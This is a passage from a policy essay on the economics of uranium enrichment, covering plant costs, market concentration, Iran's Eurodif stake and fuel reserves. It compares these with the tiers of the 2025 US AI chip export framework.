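| Eurodif, France | Diffusion | 11.3 | $157 |
| Resende, Brazil | Centrifuge (Brazilian) | 0.2 | $160 |
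| USEC, Kentucky | Diffusion | 8.0 | $163 |

Rothwell estimated that a centrifuge plant gets most of the benefit of size once it produces 2.5 to 2.9 million SWU a year, which brings its costs within 10% of the lowest level any plant could reach.

The evidence for economies of scale is weaker than it appears because it depends largely on Brazil's plant, the only small one of the five. Without Brazil, the same regression gives an exponent of 0.84 with a standard error of 0.39, which is consistent with no economies of scale.

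Brazil also differs from the others in its machines, which its navy developed. Each produced about 10 SWU a year, compared with 50 for Urenco's model. Rothwell's figures can't separate the cost of being small from the cost of developing a centrifuge, which a newcomer has to do because the suppliers won't sell theirs. Some of what he measured as an economy of scale may therefore be an effect of the controls.

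### What the high price was worth

In 2008 the spot price of enrichment was about $160 per SWU, double the 1981 price after adjusting for inflation. Rothwell explained this by ranking the world's plants by cost. Russian plants could supply about a quarter of the market at under $60 per SWU, and Urenco another quarter at $60–100. The diffusion plants in France and the United States supplied the remaining half at well over $100. Utilities could not get the roughly 40 million SWU they needed each year without the diffusion plants, so the price had to cover their electricity bills.

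Rothwell expected centrifuges to replace diffusion altogether by 2020. USEC's planned plant in Ohio would then be the most expensive one the market needed, and the price would settle near that plant's cost of about $100, a fall of almost 40%. He called the 2008 price artificial, largely because of barriers to entry. He argued that in an open market, newcomers with centrifuges would have driven the diffusion plants out of business much earlier.

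A fall of $60 per SWU would save customers $2.4 billion a year on 40 million SWU, but not all of that money was profit for the sellers. Diffusion plants produced about half the total and spent the extra money on electricity. USEC charged high prices and still had a credit rating so low that it paid heavily to borrow. Firms with centrifuges produced the other 20 million SWU, so their extra income was at most $1.2 billion a year, or $60 per SWU.

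Even this is an upper bound, because utilities buy most of their enrichment under long-term contracts. Rothwell pointed out that a low-cost producer could win such a contract by offering less than the spot price. Ux Consulting's *The Uranium Enrichment Market* (2010) valued the industry's 2009 sales at about $6.5 billion for 50 million SWU, or $130 per SWU. At that price, the extra income falls to about $600 million.

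Ordinary trade protection, as well as nonproliferation controls, shielded the diffusion plants. Russia had the cheapest enrichment in the world, but from the 1990s an American anti-dumping agreement and a European policy restricted its sales. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that these restrictions kept Russia's Tenex from exporting much more than 10 million SWU a year, half of it from diluted weapons uranium. Urenco was free to build more centrifuge plants, and the suppliers' guidelines did not require it to build them slowly.

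Rothwell wanted the market concentrated enough to keep out dangerous newcomers but varied enough that no national group could dictate prices. He did not want governments simply to open it, since that could spread the means to make weapons. He doubted that an unregulated market would reach this balance, and suggested that some international regulation of prices might make it easier to persuade other states not to enrich uranium.

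### The forecast and what happened

The last diffusion plants closed in 2012 and 2013, as Rothwell had expected, but the price per SWU fell much further than he had forecast, from $160 in 2010 to $60 in March 2016. Japan had shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, just as new centrifuge plants were starting up. Operators rarely stop a centrifuge, because it may not restart, and a centrifuge plant costs little to run once it is built. By Rothwell's figures, Urenco's New Mexico plant needed $63 per SWU to recover its full costs but only about $20 to keep running. Enrichers therefore kept producing more than the market needed.

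The spot price was back at $92 by March 2022, and Western utilities then began to look for alternatives to Russian supply. American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, up 11% in a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. That is about $73 in the 2008 dollars that Rothwell used, well below his forecast. But many of these deliveries came under older contracts, so the average lags behind the price in new contracts.

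His forecast for concentration was closer. He expected an index of about 3,500 in 2020 counting Areva and Urenco as competitors, or 4,200 counting them as one firm. Capacity figures from a 2025 World Nuclear University course, taught by Mikhail Platov of Tenex, give 3,310 and 4,080. In the table below, the figures for 2010 to 2020 come from that course, and those for 2025 come from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, using the midpoint where it gives a range.

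| Capacity (million SWU a year) | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | 28.6 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Urenco | 13.0 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Areva, later Orano | 10.8 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| USEC | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China National Nuclear Corporation | 1.3 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| **HHI** | **2,950** | **3,490** | **3,310** | **3,130** |
| HHI with Urenco and Areva/Orano as one | 3,630 | 4,310 | 4,080 | 3,760 |

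Rothwell got the total roughly right but was wrong about some of the firms. He had expected USEC to survive as a high-cost producer. Instead it ran out of money for its Ohio plant, went bankrupt in 2014 and emerged as a smaller company called Centrus. Areva cancelled its Idaho plant. Export controls did not keep either company out, and both had government support, but they could not make new plants profitable at 2010s prices. China's enrichment industry grew much faster than he had expected.

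The table also shows that a concentration figure is weak evidence of market power. Between 2010 and 2015 the index rose by more than 500 points, which should mean weaker competition, yet the price fell by more than 60%. Excess capacity affected the price more than the number of owners did.

The index also depends on what the analyst counts. Russia has by far the most capacity but uses part of it at home and part to extract more uranium-235 from old tails. Ux Consulting's figures for actual sales in 2009 give the four main firms 28%, 23%, 23% and 20%, for an index of about 2,240, some 700 points below the index for capacity in 2010. Szegedi (2026), in *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks*, reports values around or above 5,000 for the enrichment that EU utilities buy. Those values are so high because they count the EU's enrichers as a single supplier, although Orano and Urenco compete.

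Szegedi himself warns that concentration does not automatically mean market power. For similar reasons, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Market Competition in the Nuclear Industry* (2008) judged competition by ten characteristics, only one of which was market share. Prices that stayed well above an efficient plant's costs for years without attracting new suppliers would be better evidence of market power. The 2008 spot price fits that description, but prices over the following decade do not.

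### The ban on Russian uranium and the new plants

Since 2024 governments have again been deciding which enrichers may sell to whom, this time because of the war in Ukraine. An American law of May 2024 bans imports of Russian enriched uranium but allows waivers until the end of 2027. Russia responded that November with restrictions, lasting until the end of 2025, on exports to the United States and on sales elsewhere under contracts with American-registered companies.

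Trade continued despite both governments' restrictions, which evidently allowed exceptions. In 2025 Russia supplied 26% of the enrichment that American utilities bought, while plants in the United States supplied 23%. Sobalvarro (2025) reports that some critics think the ban is ineffective and expect American companies to return to Russian uranium because they lack alternatives.

If the ban takes full effect in 2028, American utilities will depend almost entirely on Urenco and Orano. China is the only other large producer, and the United States imposed a 27.5% tariff on Chinese enriched uranium in 2025. A market with two sellers has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 5,000, and these two get their centrifuges from the same manufacturer. The ban would therefore concentrate the American market more than any decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group in recent years.

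Urenco and Orano are expanding to take Russia's place. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists their projects:

| Firm and site | Added capacity (million SWU a year) | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Orano, Tricastin (France) | 2.5 | Production from 2028 |
| Orano, Oak Ridge (United States) | 7.4 | Licence application submitted |
| Urenco, Eunice (United States) | 0.7 | Complete in 2026–27 |
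| Urenco, Eunice, new building | 2.1 | First output 2032, full capacity 2036 |
| Urenco, Almelo (Netherlands) | 1.5 | Complete by 2030 |
| Urenco, Gronau (Germany) | 0.3 | Complete in 2026–27 |

These total 14.5 million SWU, about half of Russia's current capacity. But much of the new capacity will arrive years after the waivers end, and Power Magazine reports that the industry is preparing for a possible shortage in the late 2020s and early 2030s.

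China is expanding too. It has just finished another large plant at Emeishan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and the World Nuclear Association expects it to have 17 million SWU by 2030. If all these plans succeed and Russia stays the same size, the index will fall to about 2,630 without any new enrichers, because the existing four will be more equal in size.

The few real newcomers are in the United States. General Matter has leased land in Paducah, Kentucky, where USEC's diffusion plant used to run. Global Laser Enrichment, owned by Cameco and the Australian firm Silex, plans a laser enrichment plant in the same town. Centrus is adding centrifuges in Ohio to make fuel enriched to almost 20% for new types of reactor. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded enrichment contracts to three companies.

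The location of the new plants fits the recipients' account, since higher prices have attracted new firms only in the United States, which already enriches uranium. If scale alone kept newcomers out, these firms should have stayed out too. But the United States is also the largest customer in the West, and its government is paying part of the cost. A firm looking for buyers and subsidies would probably have gone there even without export controls.

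### Who else would have entered

A better test is to compare countries that wanted an enrichment industry and see what the successful ones had in common.

| Country | Enough home demand for an efficient plant? | Proven centrifuges from abroad? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes, from Russia, then its own | 11 million SWU in 2025 |
| France | Yes | Yes, from the venture with Urenco | 7.5 million SWU, replacing diffusion |
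| United States | Yes | Yes, in Urenco's plant | 4.3 million SWU; USEC's own design stalled |
| Japan | Yes, until 2011 | No | No enriched uranium since 2019 |
| Brazil | No | No | 0.05–0.06 million SWU |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No plant |

The three successes all obtained working machines from an established maker. They were also all nuclear-weapon states that already enriched uranium, and suppliers have been willing to transfer the technology to such states. Russian centrifuges still account for about 1.5 million SWU of China's capacity, and Chinese engineers developed their own designs for the rest. *China's Uranium Enrichment* (Zhang 2025) links the recent growth to the fuel that China's new reactors will need. China shows how quickly a latecomer can grow if it has machines to start from and a large home market.

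Japan had the market and the permission, but its attempt to develop its own centrifuges failed. It planned a capacity of 1.5 million SWU at Rokkasho and has so far installed less than a tenth of that in newer machines. The American government's own centrifuge design has not produced a commercial plant either, after decades of work. Good centrifuges are evidently hard to develop even for rich countries with excellent engineers, and the suppliers' restraint is directly relevant to that difficulty. But six countries are too few to prove that the restraint mattered, particularly when the successful ones had so much else in common.

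Brazil's plant at Resende shows what a country can do without that help. The first phase of construction, from 2000 to 2023, gave Brazil enough capacity to meet 70% of the needs of Angra 1, the smaller of its two working reactors. The second phase should cover both reactors and a third, unfinished one by 2037. Urenco's New Mexico plant has nearly 80 times Resende's present capacity.

Brazil could still easily afford to go ahead, because a small plant's total losses are small. Rothwell estimates $160 per SWU for Brazilian enrichment and a future market price of $100, so the 203,000 SWU a year that Brazil then planned would cost about $12 million a year more than imports. High costs keep a plant like Resende out of the export market, but they would not stop a state that wanted enrichment for other reasons, such as having its own supply. Governments therefore can't rely on economies of scale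 to prevent proliferation.

South Korea is the most plausible missing competitor. A large reactor needs about 120,000 SWU a year, so a plant of Rothwell's efficient size would serve 21 to 24 of them. Among countries that do not already enrich, only South Korea has that many reactors running on enriched fuel, and they use roughly 3 million SWU a year. With Urenco-type machines, a Korean plant could expect costs of about $63–75 per SWU in 2008 dollars. It would have lost money at 2016 prices but would have a reasonable chance of paying for itself now.

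An enrichment industry doesn't strictly need home demand. The Netherlands hosts 5.1 million SWU of capacity and has one power reactor, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still enriches for export. Without controls, a uranium producer such as Australia or Canada might have bought centrifuges and enriched for export too. But such newcomers would have had to win customers from established firms during the long surplus after Fukushima, when even Areva and USEC gave up.

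The controls have therefore probably kept out one serious competitor and perhaps two or three more, but ending them would not have made enrichment an industry of many small firms. If South Korea added a 3-million-SWU plant to the capacity that existed in 2025, the concentration index would fall from 3,130 to about 2,880. Five such newcomers would bring it to about 2,140, still above the American threshold. Rosatom, which inherited its plants from the Soviet state, accounts for most of the concentration, nearly 2,000 points of the 2025 index.

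Firms already in the market still benefit from keeping out even one competitor. At the average American price in 2025, South Korea's 3 million SWU would sell for about $330 million a year.

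## Whether shared ownership or guaranteed supply answers the complaint

Suppliers that keep centrifuge technology to themselves could try to compensate the states they exclude by selling them a share in an existing plant, guaranteeing them fuel in an emergency, or limiting the price those states pay. Governments have tried shared ownership since the 1970s and have stocked two fuel reserves since 2010, but they have never regulated the international price of enrichment.

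### Two ways to share a plant

In 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, the legal basis of Urenco. Each already had a centrifuge programme, and they agreed to pool the technology. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously, so any one of them can block a transfer of technology to another country.

France offered its partners much less in Eurodif, the consortium behind the diffusion plant at Tricastin. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the partners helped fund a single plant in France and bought enriched uranium from it. French law alone governed the plant, and only France had access to the technology.

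Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes the shareholdings from a 1977 American report. France held 28% of Eurodif directly, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company owned 60% by France and 40% by Iran. Iran's indirect share of Eurodif was therefore 10%, and France's total share was 43%.

The French arrangement was safer, because foreign investors never learned how to build the plant. A.Q. Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands, although he might have stolen them from a purely Dutch programme too. But without technical information, Eurodif's investors could not easily judge decisions such as whether the company should invest in a new process.

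Urenco's partners are on a more equal footing, but it is a poor model for a country that has no enrichment technology. The three founders brought their own, and no fourth state has joined the treaty. A newcomer with only money to offer would be asking them to share secrets, which the suppliers' guidelines discourage.

### What Iran got for its money

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to help build the Eurodif plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment and took 20% of Coredif, a company the partners had created to study a second plant. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power, and Iran cancelled its contract and stopped paying.

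Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the loan. That is a return of roughly 3% a year, about half the American inflation rate over the same period.

By this time Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for the uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect 10% of Eurodif, but the 1991 agreements gave it no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). It was still entitled to dividends until February 2007, when France blocked them because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) quotes an Areva spokeswoman as saying that Iran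 had never received "a single gram" of enriched uranium from France.

Iranian officials concluded that foreign suppliers were unreliable and that Iran had to make its own fuel. Hibbs reports that Iran also blamed the Nuclear Suppliers Group for denying it fuel and technology, and that this argument appealed to other developing countries at the IAEA.

The Eurodif episode only partly supports Iran's conclusion. Iran itself cancelled the original contract, and it had bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, four years before the settlement, so the French refusal can't have started its enrichment programme. But the episode does show that a minority stake is worth little in a political dispute if the plant and the technology are in another country. France could withhold uranium from a government it distrusted, which was an advantage for security but made the investment useless to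 Iran as a guarantee of supply.

### A regional consortium for Iran

Negotiators have nevertheless returned to shared ownership several times to settle the dispute over Iran's programme. According to Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), the United States insisted in the 1970s that Iran make a planned reprocessing plant multinational and invite Pakistan to join. The plan was not carried out, and Pakistan later built a bomb. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian soil if Iran gave up enrichment at home. Iranian officials thought this looked much like Eurodif, and they gave mixed replies.

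In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They disagreed about where to put the plant. Iran wanted to keep enriching on its own territory, while the United States wanted Iranian enrichment to end, at least eventually. Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American proposal in early June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites nine days later.

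No consortium has formed. The proposals reported in the autumn of 2026 concern Iran's existing highly enriched uranium. Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that Iran offered in September to dilute it and transfer it to a third party. A draft framework the following month would also send it to another country or reduce it, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* names Kazakhstan as a possible custodian. In early November an Iranian official said that Tehran had sent a further proposal but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

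The disagreement about location would be hard to resolve even between friendlier governments. If the plant is in Iran, foreign staff can monitor it, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines. If it is across the Gulf, Iran has to trust a neighbour to deliver, as it once trusted France.

### Fuel reserves in Kazakhstan and Siberia

A fuel reserve is a simpler remedy because the recipient doesn't have to own any part of a plant. An IAEA presentation describes guaranteed supply as a series of fallbacks. A utility first buys on the ordinary market. If that supply fails for political reasons, other suppliers and their governments step in. If they fail too, the country can turn to a reserve.

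The IAEA owns one such reserve, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride. Donors contributed $150 million, enough for about 20 years of operation, according to NucNet. They included the European Union, the United States, Kuwait, Norway, the Emirates, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The IAEA will supply a member state if:

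- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant;
- the state can't get enriched uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the latest IAEA report found no diversion of declared material;
- the IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue in that state.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria. Before the uranium leaves, the state pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

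A second reserve, which Russia keeps at Angarsk in Siberia, holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian analyst who describes it in Yudin's volume, put its value at $300 million in early 2011. The criteria are similar. Russia has promised in advance to issue the export licences, so the Director General can order a delivery without asking the Board, whose members might include the governments that cut off the buyer. Russia pays for storage and for transport to St Petersburg, and the buyer pays the previous month's average spot price.

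The International Uranium Enrichment Center is next to the reserve. Russia and Kazakhstan founded it in 2007, and Armenia and Ukraine later joined. As in Eurodif, members hold shares but have no access to the technology. Each partner could buy a 10% stake for about $100,000, which came with dividends and a guaranteed 60,000 SWU a year at market prices. Russia intends to keep a majority. The center owns no centrifuges and relies on 600,000 SWU of capacity reserved at a Russian plant. A partner's quota covers about half the annual needs of one large reactor. That is useful to Armenia but not to Ukraine, which had 15 reactors when it joined.

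These arrangements have been used very little. The Ulba plant says that no one has requested uranium from the IAEA bank since it opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. There also seems to be no public record of a withdrawal from the Russian reserve. By February 2011 the enrichment center had made one delivery, under a pilot contract with an unnamed customer.

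An unused reserve may still be worth having as insurance, but these two reserves could not protect a large buyer for long. The IAEA's 90-tonne reserve contains about 61 tonnes of uranium, which took roughly 300,000 to 430,000 separative work units (SWU) to enrich, depending on the enrichment level. South Korea uses that much in five to eight weeks.

A country would also need a company to turn the uranium into fuel assemblies. Szegedi points out that assemblies are specific to a reactor's design, and a new supplier's assemblies need safety analysis and national approval before an operator can load them. A state that had lost its usual fuel manufacturer could have a claim on the bank's uranium and still be unable to run its reactor.

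Ukraine terminated its nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia, its main supplier, in August 2022, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector* (2022) reports. Its share in Angarsk did not help it find another source, and it turned to Western companies. In June 2026 Britain announced £210 million of export finance so that Ukraine's nuclear utility could buy enriched uranium from Urenco over the next two years, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). Ukraine did not need the IAEA bank because it could still buy on the market as long as someone helped it pay. The finance also brought business to Urenco, which the British government partly owns.

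### Why recipient states opposed the guarantees

The reserves came out of a debate that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, began in 2003 by calling for international control of enrichment and reprocessing. Governments, companies and the Nuclear Threat Initiative put forward twelve proposals between 2005 and 2007, most of them for guaranteed supply. Yudin writes that some states without a fuel industry saw the proposals as an attempt to take away their rights under Article IV, give a supplier "cartel" control of the market and add a new form of discrimination to the treaty.

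They had grounds for suspicion. According to Khlopkov, a 2005 American offer of a fuel reserve and a 2006 joint plan by six enriching countries both restricted participants' right to develop enrichment at home. Russia's first draft for Angarsk admitted only countries without enrichment plants. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine told the IAEA that they would not give up the option of enrichment, and Russia dropped the condition. Australia and Canada are rich countries that export uranium, so the objection did not come only from developing countries.

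The Russian reserve met resistance even without the condition. The Board of Governors voted on it in November 2009, with 23 members in favor, eight against and three abstaining. A state that loses nothing by a voluntary offer might still oppose it for fear that suppliers will later use it as a reason to refuse technology. That fear was reasonable because the suppliers' guidelines already encouraged buyers to rely on the commercial market.

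Britain proposed a promise of supply rather than a stockpile. In a draft agreement that the IAEA published, the supplier state promises not to interrupt enrichment supplies as long as the buyer continues to meet its international obligations and the supplier's published export licensing standards. The supplier writes those standards, and the passage does not cover what happens if it tightens them.

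The reserves were also designed not to address the commercial complaint. Yudin reports that suppliers and buyers agreed not to disturb the existing market, and the Angarsk center does not resell its product there. In 2008, a buyer paying the spot price for uranium from a reserve would have paid the same high price for enrichment as everyone else. A guarantee also does not help a country that wants to sell enrichment itself.

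### Regulating the price

Rothwell suggested international price regulation to persuade states not to enrich, which would deal with the price directly. He argued that it would sacrifice little economic efficiency, because the sums at stake in enrichment are small compared with the consequences of proliferation. In a working-paper version, he noted that governments usually regulate or nationalise an industry in which large plants have such an advantage and the wider costs to society are hard to measure. Many countries treat their electricity networks this way.

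No government seems to have taken up the proposal, so there is no official explanation of why it failed. One obstacle was the old diffusion plants, which still supplied half the market at a cost of about $160 per SWU. If a regulator had capped the price at $100 in 2008, these plants would have lost money on every sale, and closing them would have caused a shortage.

The regulator could have avoided this by paying each plant its own costs and charging customers the average. If Russian plants produced at $35 and supplied a quarter of the market, Urenco produced at $63 and supplied another quarter, and diffusion plants supplied the rest at $160, the average would have been about $105. Customers would have saved a third, mostly at the expense of Rosatom and Urenco. The governments behind those firms would have had to agree, and no international body could have forced them to.

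The price then collapsed without any regulation, which removed the immediate reason for a cap. It has since risen, but a discount might not change many decisions, because a 10% discount on enrichment would cut the cost of nuclear power by half a percent at most. A country like Brazil, which already pays extra to enrich its own uranium, is unlikely to stop because foreign uranium has become slightly cheaper.

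### Money, fuel, technology and control

The remedies differ in what they share with states that don't have enrichment technology of their own.

| Arrangement | Money | Fuel | Technology | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Profits for the owners | Commercial sales | The three treaty partners | Each partner government has a veto |
| Eurodif | Dividends, which France blocked for Iran in 2007 | A share of output, which Iran never received | France only | Minority shareholders under French law |
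| Angarsk enrichment center | Dividends | 60,000 SWU a year for a 10% stake | Russia only | Russia keeps a majority |
| Russian reserve | None | Emergency supply at the spot price | None | The IAEA orders deliveries; Russia must ship |
| IAEA bank | None | Emergency supply at the cost of restocking | None | The IAEA owns the uranium and decides |
| Price regulation | Lower prices | No guarantee | None | Depends on who sets the price |

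For a country with one or two reactors and no wish to enrich, a fuel reserve and a reliable market nearly meet the practical need. South Korea needs more because it wants to sell fuel with its reactors. A minority share in a foreign plant would give it some of the profits from enrichment, but the host government could still decide whether to deliver. Proposals to share the benefits of AI without sharing the technology would similarly leave control with the supplier.

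A supplier could go further by building a plant in the recipient's country and keeping the centrifuge designs secret. Urenco runs a plant in New Mexico without sharing its designs with the United States, and the American-Saudi agreement allows for something similar. With such a plant, South Korea could sell fuel along with its reactors and keep part of the profit. But the supplier would have to stay to maintain the machines, and could withdraw its staff in a dispute. The South Korean government could also seize the plant and try to make weapons material with it, even without knowing how to build another. Suppliers could therefore meet much of South Korea's commercial complaint without handing over the technology, but they would have to accept more of the risk that their restrictions are meant to prevent.

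## The case that AI access tiers would repeat the nuclear pattern

When an American cloud company builds a data centre abroad, local customers can rent its computers and AI models while the company keeps the technology, much as Urenco keeps its centrifuge designs secret in New Mexico. A local company can compete only if it can buy enough of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. American export law covers the best of these chips, even those made in Taiwan, because they use American technology.

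A tiered AI regime lets some states develop or freely buy frontier AI, the most capable current models, while limiting what others may have. The United States wrote a detailed one in January 2025 and dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, so there is no market data on its effects. But its text sets out who would have been allowed to build what.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, gave mainly security reasons for its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could strengthen cyberattacks and hostile armies. A thief could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and send them anywhere instantly. The bureau therefore required a licence to export advanced chips, or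 the weights of the most capable closed models, to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's group. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, once they certify how they will use the chips |
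| Middle | Most other countries, including 17 members of the European Union | About 1,700 chips a year per buyer without a licence, then a national limit of about 50,000 for 2025–2027 |
| Bottom | China, Macau, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |

The limits are set in units of computing power. The national limit is 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equates this with 50,000 advanced chips, or about 15,800 units per chip. A government that aligned its export controls and security policies with Washington's could double its country's limit.

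To qualify for the top group, a country needed measures against the diversion of technology and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests the United States shares with its allies. A state with a strong AI industry could meet the second condition more easily than one trying to build an industry. The bureau wanted companies in the middle group to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", so the rule would have limited what they could make as well as how much they could buy.

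### Building the same data centre twice

Companies with large projects could apply for "validated end user" status, which came in a universal and a national form. Only companies based in the top group could have the universal form.

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the top group | Companies from almost anywhere outside the bottom group |
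| Where it applied | Worldwide, except the bottom group | One country per application |
| Limit on chips | 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the top group, and 7% in any one country there | About 40,000 per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Customer lists | Not required | Required |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

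Suppose the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion had gone into force and an American cloud company wanted 100,000 chips in a Polish data centre by the end of 2025. The company would apply once for universal status, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would aim to decide within 30 days. If the company owned 2 million advanced chips, its quota for Poland would be 7% of them, or 140,000, so the project would fit. The company would have to notify the bureau 180 days before sending any chips to the new site, but it would not need a licence for them. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the chips would not count towards Poland's national limit either.

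A Polish company without special status would have to share 50,000 chips with every other such buyer in the country, so it couldn't complete the project. It therefore applies for national status, which also requires Poland's government to have an arrangement with the United States. The company must submit a list of its current and potential customers and show that it can tell whether the chips have left Poland, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. If the bureau approves, the company may have 100,000 chips by the end of the year, exactly the number the project needs. It has to apply again if it wants to build in the Czech Republic.

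The American company would still have a better product once both data centres were running. It could store the weights of the most capable closed models in Poland and run them there for local customers. The Polish company could not do this in its own data centre unless it let a company from the top group operate it. A Polish bank that wanted to run a frontier model on computers inside Poland would probably have to rent them from a foreign company.

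The limit on chips was less of a disadvantage for the Polish company. By 2027 it could have had 320,000 chips in Poland, while an American company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide to place that many there under the 7% quota. Both had to meet the same demanding security standards, and neither could train a frontier model in Poland without permission. The American company's advantages were mainly speed, privacy for its customers and the right to hold the best models.

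The percentage quotas also favoured big companies over small ones. A French cloud company with 50,000 chips could have installed only 3,500 of them in Poland under universal status.

A nuclear supplier state can argue that any commercial gain from its rules is incidental to security. The American government had a harder time arguing this because the bureau named technological leadership as a requirement of national security. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and praised the universal status for "keeping frontier training at home". Companies with either status also had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. The bureau saw this as a security measure, but it would also have protected Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, by keeping customers away from the main foreign alternative.

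### Complaints from Europe and from Nvidia

Most European Union members were in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists all 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and the three Baltic states. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission replied that the union was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The reply, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, also asked for chip purchases "without limitations".

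In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned of "artificial divisions" in the European single market. They had good reason, because under the rule a Polish company could not get the top group's licence-free treatment by building in Germany. The exemption depended on both where a buyer had its headquarters and where it put the chips.

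Poland's immediate loss would have been small. Its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, expected the country to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 chips if he meant the national limit. He objected more to the uncertainty, because the US government could set another limit just as arbitrarily. He later said the outgoing American administration could not give a specific reason for putting Poland in the middle group, according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*.

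Others in Poland worried that the rule would limit what the country could become. *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (Notes from Poland, 2025) quotes Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, who took the rule to mean that countries like his should "forget about developing their own superintelligence". South Korea has a similar grievance over enrichment. It can buy all the fuel its reactors need, but it wants to make and sell fuel itself.

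Nvidia complained for the opposite reason. Like an American reactor exporter, it faced limits on how much it could sell to willing buyers. It called the rule "sweeping overreach", and eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* lists it among the companies with much to lose.

Poland's complaint and Nvidia's partly conflict. If an American cloud company bought the chips that a Polish company could not, Nvidia would sell just as many, and only the data centre's ownership would change. Nvidia would lose sales only if nobody took the Polish company's place, but then American cloud companies would not have gained the business. The rule could have shifted some purchases to American companies and prevented others.

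Microsoft, one of the largest American cloud companies, also asked the Trump administration to ease the restrictions. This counts against the idea that the cloud companies wrote the rule for their own benefit. The rule could still have helped them against local competitors, even if they disliked its quotas on their own expansion.

### What came after the framework

In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The next major policy was an order President Trump signed in July to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The order's purpose, as stated in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to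 have American technology and standards "adopted worldwide".

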